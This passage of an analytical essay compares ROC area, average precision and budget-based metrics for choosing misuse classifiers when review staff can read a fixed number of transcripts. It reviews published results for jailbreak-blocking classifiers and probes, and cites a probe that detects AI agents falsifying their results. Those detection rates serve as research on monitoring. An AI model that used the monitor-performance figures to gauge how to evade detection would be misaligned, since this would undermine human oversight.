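| 3 to 7 | 187 in 3,394 | 171 in 3,349 |

A clinic that could follow up only about 110 women would find more cancers with film, while one that could follow up 3,400 would find more with digital. In the middle row, digital finds slightly more cancers, but its list is 112 readings longer. If the clinic randomly dropped 112 of the digital readings with a score of 4, it would expect to keep about 129 cancers, compared with 136 for film. So film finds more cancers until the list reaches roughly 1,170 readings, and digital finds more after that.

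Film's entire lead in average precision comes from readings scored 5 to 7, which are less than 0.3% of the total. We learn little from either measure about the cancers that radiologists thought least suspicious, even though more than a third of the cancers got the lowest score on both kinds of image.

*A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* (Zhou, Zhe and colleagues, 2021), which Yuan also co-wrote, gives a clearer clinical example. It compares two models that predict which girls treated for cancer will suffer ovarian failure. One uses the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, which is already in the medical chart. The other uses the dose that reached the ovaries, which specialists have to estimate at extra cost. In a test on 875 survivors, 50 of whom had ovarian failure, the prescribed-dose model had a slightly higher ROC area (0.96 against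 0.94) but a much lower average precision (0.46 against 0.68).

The ovarian-dose model separated cases from non-cases better for all but the lowest-scoring tenth of the cases. Its lower ROC area is therefore due to about five women with ovarian failure whom it ranked far too low. Of the 37 survivors to whom it gave a risk of at least 50%, 30 had ovarian failure, compared with 6 of 13 for the cheaper model. These groups differ in size, so part of the contrast reflects how high each model's predicted risks are rather than how well it ranks survivors. The Brier score also favoured the ovarian-dose model, and it compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, so it doesn't share average precision's emphasis on the top of a ranking. The extra cost looks worthwhile for a doctor deciding whom to counsel about fertility, although a choice based on ROC area alone would have favoured the cheaper model.

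### Is rarity the reason?

These examples are about screening and risk prediction, but a broader claim has spread in machine learning that average precision is the better measure whenever positives are rare. A common source is *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). The claim was still circulating in April 2026, when *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare classes, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, both warned that ROC area can mislead when classes are very unequal.

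McDermott and colleagues, whose theorems challenge this claim, also traced how it spread. Using language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The most frequent citation is a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which says that precision–recall curves can be more informative when positives are rare but doesn't discuss whether to prefer the area under them to the area under ROC curves. The claim could still be true despite the poor sourcing, so the arguments for and against it matter more than the citations.

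One argument is that ROC area makes a classifier look better than it is when positives are rare. A classifier with a ROC area of 0.95 can still produce mostly false alarms, which would disappoint anyone who reads 0.95 as "nearly perfect". McDermott and colleagues grant that this can make ROC area a poor way to communicate performance, but point out that choosing between classifiers depends only on how they compare. Average precision can also make a classifier look better than it is. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes an image benchmark on which 90% of the test items count as anomalies, so random guessing gets an average precision of about 0.90.

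Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend ROC area with simulations. They drew scores for three classifiers of different quality, lowered the prevalence of positives from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, and repeated this 1,000 times. ROC area did not change and kept the classifiers in the same order, while average precision fell steeply. They also tried dividing average precision by the prevalence, subtracting the prevalence from it, and rescaling it. None of these adjustments removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of the fall depends on the classifier.

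This is a good reason not to compare average precision between two datasets with different prevalence. It matters less when choosing between two classifiers on the same data, because prevalence is the same for both. Richardson and colleagues themselves call the precision–recall curve highly informative for that purpose.

They also found that the roles reverse when the extra negatives are all easy ones, which score below every positive. ROC area then goes up and average precision doesn't change. For example, if we add 90 benign transcripts to the ten from the previous section, and classifier A ranks them all at the very bottom, its ROC area rises from 0.714 to 0.979 while its average precision stays at 0.681. Classifier B's ROC area also reaches 0.979 if it ranks the added transcripts last. Richardson and colleagues would say, correctly, that ROC area has gone up because the task has become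 easier, but someone who has to read the top of the list would notice no improvement.

How rarity affects a measure therefore depends on what the additional negatives are like. Copying every control equally, as in the prostate example, assumes that as the healthy population grows, the proportion who are hard to distinguish from patients stays the same. Adding only easy negatives assumes that the total number of such people stays the same. Most real populations probably fall somewhere in between, and only data from them can show where.

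### Rare positives and short lists

The claim about rarity mixes two things: how few positives there are, and how far down the list anyone will look. Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation, which Richardson and colleagues reused, makes it possible to vary them separately. It has two classifiers with exactly the same ROC area, 0.8. The early classifier gives some positives scores that hardly any negative reaches, but scatters the others over the whole range. The late classifier places few positives at the very top but leaves few at the bottom. The table shows how many of 1,000 positives each would find on average:

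| Positives | Share of the list that people read | Early classifier | Late classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 2,000 | Top 5% | 100 | 80 |
| 1,000 in 2,000 | Top 75% | 885 | 957 |
| 1,000 in 100,000 | Top 5% | 463 | 181 |
| 1,000 in 100,000 | Top 75% | 930 | 996 |

Whether half the items are positive or only 1% are, the early classifier does better when people read the top 5% of the list, and the late one does better when they read the top 75%. Making positives rarer greatly widens the gap at 5%. Average precision is higher for the early classifier in all four rows: 0.84 against 0.74 when half the items are positive, and 0.26 against 0.03 when 1% are. Someone who chose average precision because positives were rare, and then read three-quarters of the list, would have picked the wrong classifier.

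People can easily confuse rarity with limited follow-up because the two usually occur together. When a disease affects one person in a thousand, no health service can follow up most of the population, so it usually has to choose a small group. But either condition can occur without the other. A blood bank may retest a large share of its donations for a rare infection because missing one would be a disaster. A university may have room for only a few of its many excellent applicants.

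The two sides disagree most directly about cancer screening. Yuan and colleagues recommend average precision for it, to avoid "raising too many red flags". McDermott and colleagues use early cancer screening as their example of when to prefer ROC area. They reason that a missed cancer is the worst outcome, so doctors will set a low cut-off, and correcting mistakes among the highest scores won't change who gets missed. Neither argument depends on cancer being rare, and both are sound if you accept their assumptions about the cut-off. The mammography table is consistent with both.

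### What medical guidance recommends

A large group of medical statisticians and AI researchers has since favored ROC area. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It recommended that every study report ROC area, a calibration plot (which checks whether, say, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill), a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 with the same four recommendations.

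The group sees "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when a condition is rare. In its view, how common a condition is in the population and how harmful a mistake would be for a given decision are separate questions, and average precision confuses them. Because average precision leaves out true negatives (healthy people the model correctly does not flag), it builds in a judgement about how harmful different mistakes are without stating that judgement. The group also says average precision has no clear interpretation. This seems harsh, since it is the precision to expect when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen person with the condition.

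The objection about true negatives is serious in a clinic, where a doctor decides about each patient and an unnecessary operation does harm. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, similarly say that average precision may be useful for retrieving records of a rare disease, but that screening and diagnosis must also account for the negatives. The objection is much weaker when the number of people to follow up is fixed. If two tests each flag 500 people from the same population, the one that finds more of the ill also flags fewer healthy people, so counting the true negatives adds nothing to the comparison.

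Van Calster and colleagues accept that true negatives may hardly matter in some uses outside medicine, and they make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where it isn't clear what would count as a negative. Their worked example, a model for judging ovarian tumours before surgery, isn't a hard test for ROC area, because 49% of the 894 women had cancer. The two measures give similar values on it (0.91 for ROC area and 0.89 for average precision).

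Some medical researchers report both measures. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, gives ROC area to allow comparison with earlier studies, and average precision to show how well the model does among the patients it ranks highest.

The third item in the guidance may be the most useful for this dispute. The group suggests measuring clinical usefulness by net benefit, which is the number of cases found minus the false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of finding a case, all divided by the number of patients. For the ovarian tumours, surgeons were willing to perform up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer they treated, so a false alarm counts for one-ninth. At the cut-off matching that trade-off, the model found 414 cancers with 164 false alarms among 894 patients, so its net benefit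 was (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44.

The same calculation works for the mammograms, without the division and with the best cut-off for each kind of image. If a false alarm is a ninth as bad as finding a cancer is good, the best choice for both is to follow up scores of 5 and above. The result is then 56 for film and 47 for digital. If a false alarm is only a fiftieth as bad, it is worth following up more women, and digital does better, with 123 to film's 118. Prevalence is the same in both calculations, so the ranking changes because of the harm assigned to a false alarm. If a clinic can follow up exactly 1,000 women, that harm doesn't affect which kind of image is better, because each extra cancer on the list takes the place of a false alarm.

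## Which measure picks the better classifier when the number of reviews is fixed?

A provider whose staff read exactly 500 transcripts a day doesn't have to decide how bad a false alarm is, and neither does a clinic with exactly 1,000 follow-up places. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows why in a few lines of algebra.

They assume that acting on a case costs C whether or not the case is real, and that missing a real case costs L. Only the ratio matters, so they set L to 1 and write c for the cost of acting. They count costs from a zero point at which every decision is right. A false alarm then costs c, and a miss costs 1 − c, because catching the case would have cost c anyway. Suppose that staff review K transcripts, that the day's log contains m harmful ones, and that T of those are in the queue. There are K − T false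 alarms and m − T misses, so:

Total cost = c(K − T) + (1 − c)(m − T) = cK + (1 − c)m − T

K, m and c are the same for every classifier, so the classifier with the largest T, which is catches at K, has the lowest total loss. The same is true under other weightings. If each false alarm has weight a and each miss has weight b, the total loss is aK + bm − (a + b)T, which also falls as T rises.

Precision at K is T/K, where T is the number of harmful transcripts among the K reviewed. Recall at K is T/m, where m is the number of harmful transcripts in the log. Since K and m are the same for every classifier, both measures rank classifiers in the same order as T. Net benefit also gives this order, because with each false alarm weighted by w, it equals ((1 + w)T − wK)/N, where N is the number of transcripts in the log, and this increases with T.

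Flores and colleagues spend most of their paper arguing against measures of this kind. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and they complain that researchers often use fixed-threshold or top-K measures for decisions that don't compete with each other, such as when a doctor can treat one patient without refusing another. That objection doesn't apply to their own example of intensive-care beds, or to limited review, where each transcript in the queue takes a place that another could have had.

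### Three classifiers for the invented log

The invented log has 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, and staff read 500. Suppose that the provider has three candidate classifiers (new ones, unrelated to the pair that ranked ten transcripts):

| Classifier | Ranks of the 100 harmful transcripts | ROC area | Average precision | Catches in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 at ranks 1 to 30, 70 evenly between 501 and 40,000 | 0.986 | 0.30 | 30 |
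| B | 60 evenly over ranks 1 to 500, 40 evenly between 501 and 200,000 | 0.960 | 0.07 | 60 |
| C | 100 evenly between 501 and 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.009 | 0 |

The staff would find twice as many harmful transcripts with B as with A, and none with C. But average precision is highest for A, and ROC area is highest for C.

B is also the right choice when misses are weighted more heavily than false alarms. With a weight of 1 for each false alarm and 50 for each miss, the day's total is 3,970 for A, 2,440 for B and 5,500 for C. If the weight for a miss is only 5, the totals are 820, 640 and 1,000, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same.

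I should be careful about how much these three prove, since the numbers are built to force a disagreement.

 

Classifier C is the least realistic. It would have to score 500 benign transcripts, perhaps crime fiction or security research, above every case of real misuse. A is easier to imagine, since it could be a classifier that recognises one blatant kind of misuse with certainty and detects the rest only weakly. If one classifier ranks its first harmful transcript at least as high as its rival ranks its own first, and the same holds for the second and every later one, no measure discussed so far will prefer the rival. These measures can therefore favour different classifiers only when neither classifier meets that condition.

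In Su and colleagues' terms, A has more momentum and B has more stamina, and a budget of 500 reviews is large enough for stamina to matter more. McDermott and colleagues advise using average precision when only the top candidates go forward, as happens here, but that advice fails in this case.

The case for A is stronger if staff can stop early. All 30 of A's catches come in the first 30 reviews, and the next 470 transcripts are benign. B's 30 extra catches therefore take 470 extra reviews, or about 16 each. A provider that thought one more catch was worth fewer than 16 reviews would do better to use A and stop after 30. That view seems unlikely for planned violence or child exploitation, and staff would also have to know that the next 470 transcripts were benign.

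### Why neither measure sees the queue

The queue's false positive rate can't exceed about 0.0005. The part of the ROC plot that staff can review is therefore at most about 0.0005 wide and 1 high, so it adds at most about 0.0005 to ROC area. The gap between A and B is 0.026, about 50 times as much. Nearly all of that gap comes from harmful transcripts that nobody will read. A's 70 misses have an average rank of about 20,000, while B's 40 misses have an average rank of about 100,000.

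A classifier with a very high ROC area can also miss every harmful transcript. If it put all 100 harmful transcripts at ranks 501 to 600, its ROC area would be 0.9995, but reviewers who read only the top 500 would catch none of them. A classifier that catches 60 can have a ROC area anywhere from 0.60 to 0.9998, depending mostly on where it ranks the 40 it misses.

Average precision depends heavily on the queue, and a classifier needs at least 22 catches to reach A's average precision on this log. But a classifier with 60 catches could have any average precision from 0.04 to 0.66, because the measure also depends on the order of transcripts within the queue. That order doesn't change the number of catches if people read all 500.

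An obvious fix is to cut average precision off at rank 500. Du, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *An Efficient Method for Rare Spectra Retrieval in Astronomical Databases*, used a truncated version to look for 450 carbon stars among about 100,000 other stellar spectra. Their version uses the same divisor as that of Manzhos and colleagues. They truncated it because astronomers have time to check only the top of the list, a reason that would also apply to misuse.

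On the invented log, that divisor is 100, the number of harmful transcripts. Each of A's 30 catches has a precision of 1, so A scores 0.30. Each of B's 60 catches has a precision of about 0.12, so B scores 0.07. C's score falls to 0, which is an improvement, but A still scores higher than B. Dividing by 500 instead gives A 0.06 and B 0.014, which leaves the order unchanged. Dividing by the number of catches gives a true average over the harmful transcripts in the queue, but it makes the problem worse, with A at 1.00 and B at 0.12.

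The failure can be more extreme. Suppose a classifier puts a harmful transcript at every fifth rank from 5 to 500. All 100 harmful transcripts are in the queue, so the staff miss none. Precision is exactly 20% at each of those ranks, so average precision is 0.20, with or without the cut-off. Classifier A has a higher average precision, 0.30, even though it misses 70 harmful transcripts.

Du and colleagues also reported precision at k and recall at k. When the number of reviews is fixed, either measure is enough to pick the better classifier.

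### The reader that average precision assumes

Average precision models how someone might read a ranked list, though probably not how a paid reviewer would. In *A new interpretation of average precision*, Robertson (2008) asked what kind of search-engine user would make it the natural measure. His user reads down the list and stops after finding enough relevant documents, so always at a relevant one. The number needed isn't known in advance, so the model gives each relevant document a probability of being the stopping point. Average precision is the expected precision at that point.

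If every relevant document is equally likely to be the last one read, this expected precision is exactly average precision. If everyone stops at the first relevant document, the expected precision is the reciprocal of that document's rank, another common measure in search. Robertson calls the equal-chance assumption naive because far more people probably stop after a few relevant documents than after many.

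Earlier critics objected that users don't know how many relevant documents exist, so they couldn't stop this way. Robertson replies that the model describes a population of users, not one person's plan. Some people want a single answer while others want nearly every relevant document, and subjects with more relevant documents may attract people who need to read more.

*Beyond Cumulated Gain and Average Precision* (2012) restates the same model as a series of decisions. The reader always continues past an irrelevant document. At a relevant one, the probability of stopping is 1 divided by the number of relevant documents remaining, including the current one. In the invented log, the reader stops at the first harmful transcript with probability 1/100, at the second with probability 1/99, and at the last with probability 1.

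That reader stops, on average, at about rank 14,000 with classifier A, 40,000 with B and 5,000 with C. The average workload therefore depends on the classifier, and for all three it is at least ten times the 500 transcripts the staff can review. The reader goes past rank 500 in 70% of cases with A and in every case with C.

Reviewers don't stop the way the model assumes. A shift ends when the hours run out, which can easily happen on a benign transcript. Finding a harmful transcript gives a reviewer no reason to stop and, if anything, a reason to keep going. There is also no population of users with varying needs, which Robertson needed to justify the model, because the provider wants as many harmful transcripts as it can get every day.

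His other version, the reciprocal of the first violation's rank, may be useful for reviewing a single account rather than searching a whole day's log. A reviewer who needs one clear violation to justify a ban might well stop at the first.

A rival measure called rank-biased precision is a closer match to how a review shift works. It assumes that the reader has the same chance of stopping after every document, relevant or not. *Beyond Cumulated Gain and Average Precision* criticises this assumption because a satisfied user is more likely to stop. But the assumption suits paid reviewers, who don't stop because they have found a harmful transcript. This measure picks B when the chance of stopping after each transcript is 1 in 500. A reader then gets through 500 transcripts on average and can expect to catch about 29 harmful ones with A, 38 with B and 2 with C.

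### When the budget is uncertain

Few providers can be sure that their staff will read exactly 500 transcripts every day. People fall ill, and a new kind of attack can take reviewers away from routine work. The best classifier depends on how far the budget might move:

| Reviews a day | A catches | B catches | C catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 250 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 500 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
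| 1,000 | 31 | 60 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 61 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 62 | 100 |

A beats B below 250 reviews and again above around 20,000, but C has caught everything by then. C becomes the best of the three at about 6,300 reviews. B is therefore the best choice for a provider with 500 reviewing places, and would still be the best if the provider lost almost half of them or gained ten times as many.

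Flores and colleagues recommend precision or recall at K when the budget is known, and list ROC area and average precision for when it isn't. They explain that a provider who doesn't know K faces a mixture of possible thresholds, and that ROC area reflects such a mixture. But the mixture it reflects gives little weight to small budgets. Averaging recall over every possible budget from 1 to 1,000,000, with equal weight on each, gives 0.986 for A, 0.960 for B and 0.995 for C, the same as their ROC areas to three decimal places. Half of the weight in that average falls on budgets above 500,000 reviews a day, and only 0.05% falls on budgets of 500 or fewer.

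Flores and colleagues raise a related problem. They cite the statistician David Hand's result that, when a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, ROC area averages the loss from mistakes over thresholds drawn from those scores. The weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm then depends partly on the classifier, although people should decide it.

A simpler method is to list the budgets that could occur, give each a probability, and average the catches. If staff read 300 transcripts on a quarter of days, 500 on half and 800 on the remaining quarter, A averages about 30 catches a day, B averages 54, and C averages fewer than one. The probabilities are guesses, but a provider can check how wrong they would have to be to change the choice. If staff read 500 transcripts on good days and only 100 on bad ones, A would be the better choice only if more than five days in eight were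 bad.

The average over possible review budgets should use catches or recall, not precision. All three rank classifiers identically at any single budget K, but precision divides catches by K, so averaging it gives small budgets much more influence. If every budget from 1 to 500 is equally likely, A and B average almost the same number of catches, 29.1 and 29.6. Their mean precision at K is very different, 0.23 for A and 0.11 for B, because A's top-ranked transcripts are all harmful, which gives it perfect precision when K is 10 or 20.

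### Partial ROC area

Researchers often use partial ROC area to exclude the irrelevant part of the ROC curve. It is the area under the curve up to a chosen false positive rate, and dividing it by that rate gives the average recall over that range.

Medical researchers who favor average precision have found this approach unsatisfactory. Su and colleagues object that it requires a subjective cut-off chosen in advance. Yuan and colleagues add that choosing the cut-off usually means weighing false positives against false negatives, and that the relative seriousness of these errors is hard to assess and often arbitrary. They also see the loss of ROC area's interpretation as a probability as a drawback.

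The first objection is a good one for a screening test still in the laboratory, but it mostly doesn't apply to a provider with a fixed number of reviewers. The review budget sets the cut-off at 0.0005, so nobody has to decide how bad a miss is. The partial area also keeps part of its interpretation as a probability. Divided by its width, it is the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random one of the 500 highest-scored benign transcripts.

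With that cut-off, A scores 0.30, B scores 0.33 and C scores 0. Partial ROC area picks the right classifier, B, but by a small margin given that B catches twice as many harmful transcripts as A. This is because it averages recall over all false positive rates up to the cut-off, including those near zero, where A is far ahead. If the provider instead sets the cut-off at 440 benign transcripts, the number in B's queue, A scores 0.300 and B scores 0.295, so the measure picks A.

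That sensitivity comes from a mismatch between budgets and false positive rates. A's queue holds 470 benign transcripts, B's holds 440 and C's holds 500, so no single false positive rate corresponds to 500 reviews. On the ROC plot, a fixed budget is a slightly tilted line:

100 × recall + 999,900 × false positive rate = 500

The line for K reviews runs from a false positive rate of 0.0005 at zero recall to 0.0004 at full recall. A classifier's recall at K is the height at which its curve crosses this line, and the area to the left of the line is irrelevant. Flores and colleagues similarly see no clear reason to limit the range of false positive rates, or to treat all the rates within it as equally important.

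### BEDROC, a score from drug discovery

Drug researchers have the same problem as misuse reviewers. In virtual screening, software ranks compounds by how likely each is to act on a target, such as a protein, and a laboratory tests only the top of the list. Truchon and Bayly called this the "early recognition" problem in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods* (2007) and argued that ROC area is a poor measure for it.

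They also criticised the enrichment factor, which is the precision among the top-ranked compounds divided by the overall share of active compounds, because it takes no account of the order on either side of its cut-off. Since the enrichment factor is precision at K divided by a constant, the criticism applies equally to catches at K. The criticism has some force when nobody knows how many compounds the laboratory will test. When people will read the whole queue and nothing else, ignoring that order is correct.

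Their alternative is Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of receiver operating characteristic, or BEDROC. An active compound at rank r in a list of N gets a weight of e^(−αr/N), which shrinks smoothly with rank but never reaches zero. BEDROC sums these weights and rescales the total so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weights have the same shape as those in rank-biased precision.

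Everything depends on α. According to *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies*, 1/α is roughly the fraction of the list that matters. *Benchmark of four popular virtual screening programs* uses three values, 20, 80.5 and 321.9, at which the top 8%, 2% and 0.5% of the list account for 80% of the score. On the invented log even the last of these covers 5,000 transcripts. To put 80% of the weight on the top 500, α has to be about 3,200:

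| α | Transcripts that carry 80% of the score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 80.5 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 321.9 | 5,000 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 3,200 | 500 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

At α = 20, the value Truchon and Bayly suggested, BEDROC ranks the three classifiers in the same order as ROC area. At α = 321.9, B scores clearly highest, but nobody would choose that value based on the review budget. At the α that does match the budget, B and A are practically tied, because the weights fall steeply within the queue and the harmful transcripts that B places later in it count for little.

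*Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening* reports BEDROC alongside enrichment in the top 1%, and describes BEDROC as less sensitive to an arbitrary cut-off. This holds for small changes, because a compound's weight falls gradually with rank instead of dropping from one to zero. But choosing α still means choosing how far down the list to look, and on this log that choice determines which classifier wins. The top 1% would be 10,000 transcripts, and enrichment there favours C.

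Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009), in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening*, leave it to the user to decide how much of the top of the list counts as "early". In their simulations with 1,000 compounds, 5 to 100 of them active, measures that focused too heavily on the top of the list became worse at detecting rankings that really were better there. They call this a "seesaw effect". Catches at K have the same weakness when the review budget is small, because a handful of transcripts near the cut-off can decide the comparison. Averaging catches over a realistic range of budgets reduces the influence of the exact cut-off, but it can't make up for a test set with very few harmful transcripts.

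## What do published scores of misuse classifiers say about a real review queue?

Developers test misuse classifiers on datasets in which a third or more of the examples can be harmful, while a real log may contain one harmful transcript in ten thousand. Recall will be about the same on the log if the attacks are similar, and so will the false positive rate if the benign traffic is similar. Precision and average precision will differ because they depend on prevalence. To predict how well a classifier would fill the 500-place queue, a provider needs its recall at a false positive rate of about 0.05% or less, and few published tests measure recall at rates that low.

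### What developers measure

The published scores for the two older systems are average precision. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports it for OpenAI's early moderation classifier, which sorts text into categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. In the paper's sample of prompts from real users, self-harm appeared in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%, which is close to the 0.01% rate in the invented log.

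The classifier had an average precision of 0.807 for self-harm on public text. On OpenAI's own traffic, a version trained only on public data had an average precision of 0.063. Adding synthetic examples raised that to 0.086, and labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621. Even 0.621 may not reflect performance on a live log. The validation set held about 5,500 samples, and a random sample of that size would contain about two cases of self-harm. Either the team had added more cases, or the score depends on very few prompts.

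*Llama Guard* (2023), which describes Meta's open classifier for conversations with AI systems, also used average precision for systems that output probabilities. For a wider comparison, it reported precision and recall at a cut-off of 0.5, where Llama Guard had 88% precision and 86% recall.

Newer papers mostly report the share of attacks a classifier catches at a fixed, low false positive rate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested low-compute monitors that reuse calculations Claude has already made. They considered ordinary ROC area unreliable at low false positive rates and recall at a single rate too noisy, so they used the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. They put the rates on a logarithmic scale so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%.

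That measure makes sense for a first filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious prompts to a stronger model. But on the invented log, a false positive rate of 0.1% already produces 1,000 false alarms a day, twice what the staff can read, so the whole range lies outside the review queue.

Anthropic's main classifiers block dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that one version refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers, and raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal rate on ordinary conversations is essential because an earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei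 and colleagues, 2026) compared later versions by setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and counting the attacks that still succeeded.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks, and combined nine error rates into one weighted error (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark built by a team at the research organisation CeSIA. Half of the BELLS score comes from the false positive rate and half from the detection rate on direct and disguised requests. The team tested several commercial and open products, including Llama Guard 4, which did worse than general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful.

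| Work | Main measure | Harmful test examples | Benign test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | ROC area over low false positive rates, on a log scale | About 6,500 | Several sets, one full of harmless prompts that look harmful |
| Sharma and colleagues | Jailbreaks refused, and added refusals on ordinary traffic | 5,681 new kinds of jailbreak attempt | 5,000 conversations |
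| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Successful attacks at a 0.1% refusal rate | About 7,000 | WildChat, then a month of real traffic |
| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted error | About 20,500 | About 34,000 |
| *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* | Detection and false positives, half each | 330 direct requests, plus disguised versions | 330 direct requests |

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows why developers distrust ordinary ROC area for misuse classifiers, although it studied deception by AI agents rather than misuse by users. It tested a probe for agents that falsify their results. The probe had a ROC area of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

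Even those rates may overstate how well it performs, because the false positive rate is per turn and the recall is per run. If the errors were independent, an honest run of twenty turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% setting, almost the same as the chance of catching a deceptive run. Anyone applying a published false positive rate to a log of transcripts should first check whether it is measured per transcript, per prompt or per turn.

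### From a test score to a day's flags

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a flag at any prevalence. In terms of odds it takes one multiplication:

Odds that a flagged transcript is harmful = odds before flagging × (recall / false positive rate)

When a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags a transcript, the odds that the transcript is harmful rise by a factor of 90. On a balanced test set, they rise from 1 to 1 to 90 to 1, which gives a precision of 99%. Precision is only 0.9% on the invented log, where the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to 90 to 9,999. The classifier flags about 10,089 transcripts a day there, and the staff can read a twentieth of them.

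If the false positive rate were 0.01%, the multiplier would be 9,000. The classifier would flag about 190 transcripts a day with a precision of 47%, and the staff could read them all. At 90% recall, the flags fit into the 500 review places as long as the false positive rate stays below about 0.041%.

We can also use the rule to work out the false positive rate from precision and recall, but only if we know the share of harmful examples in the test. Llama Guard's precision of 88% and recall of 86% imply a false positive rate of about 12% if half the test examples were harmful, and 1.3% if a tenth were. On the invented log, those rates would produce about 118,000 and 13,000 false alarms a day, respectively.

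A published average precision can't be converted this way, but someone with the scored test set can recalculate it by converting the precision at each harmful example to the new prevalence and then averaging.

### The Gemini probes on the invented log

Kramár and colleagues publish enough detail to apply their results to the log. The table uses their error rates for short prompts and assumes that the log's harmful transcripts resemble their short attacks. The last column assumes that when there are more than 500 flags, staff choose which ones to review at random.

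| Classifier | False positive rate | Recall | Flags a day | Precision | Catches in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe, main setting | 0.7% | 91.4% | 7,091 | 1.3% | 6 |
| Same design, stricter setting | 0.21% | 83.3% | 2,183 | 3.8% | 19 |
| Variant design, stricter setting | 0.04% | 79.4% | 479 | 17% | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.25% | 91.4% | 2,591 | 3.5% | 18 |

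The classifier misses more attacks at the stricter setting, but the staff catch three times as many because fewer of the transcripts they review are false alarms. Reading the highest scores first would probably improve on both of the first two rows. The published error rates don't show by how much, because they describe one cut-off at a time and not the order of the scores above it. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only a yes or no in this test, so its flags can't be ranked by score.

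The variant in the third row differs from the selected probe in how it combines evidence from different parts of a prompt. Its measured results suit the queue very well, but its false positive rate of 0.04% is based on only about 13 false alarms in a test set of 33,132 short benign prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.07%, or about 210 to 670 false alarms a day on the log. At the upper end, there would be more flags than reviewers could read.

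The weighted error reverses the ranking of these two designs at the stricter setting, with 0.88% for the selected design and 0.95% for the variant (lower is better). It also covers long prompts, disguised attacks and harmless questions about security, so it is a broader measure than those in the table.

Its weights are less strict about false positives than they seem. In the main setting, a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this because real attacks are rare and they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts. On the invented log, though, a point of false positives is about 10,000 transcripts, while a point of misses is one transcript. The ten-to-one weighting therefore treats one miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, twice the number of transcripts the staff read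 in a day. The stricter setting uses fifty to one, so a miss counts as much as 200 false alarms.

### How many benign transcripts a test needs

Suppose a classifier flags none of the n benign transcripts in a test. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so any rate up to about 3/n remains plausible.

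With 30,000 benign transcripts and no false positives, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000. On the invented log that would be about 100 false alarms a day, so a classifier with 90% recall might have a precision of 47% or of 100%, and the test couldn't tell which. Smaller tests leave far more room:

| Benign transcripts, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | False alarms a day on the log |
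|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 812 | 0.37% | 3,700 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The first three sizes are the numbers of direct benign prompts in BELLS, long benign prompts in the Gemini test and Claude.ai conversations in the first Anthropic paper. One of the Gemini probes actually flagged none of the 812 long benign prompts, but it also missed 88% of the long attacks, so it may just not work on long prompts.

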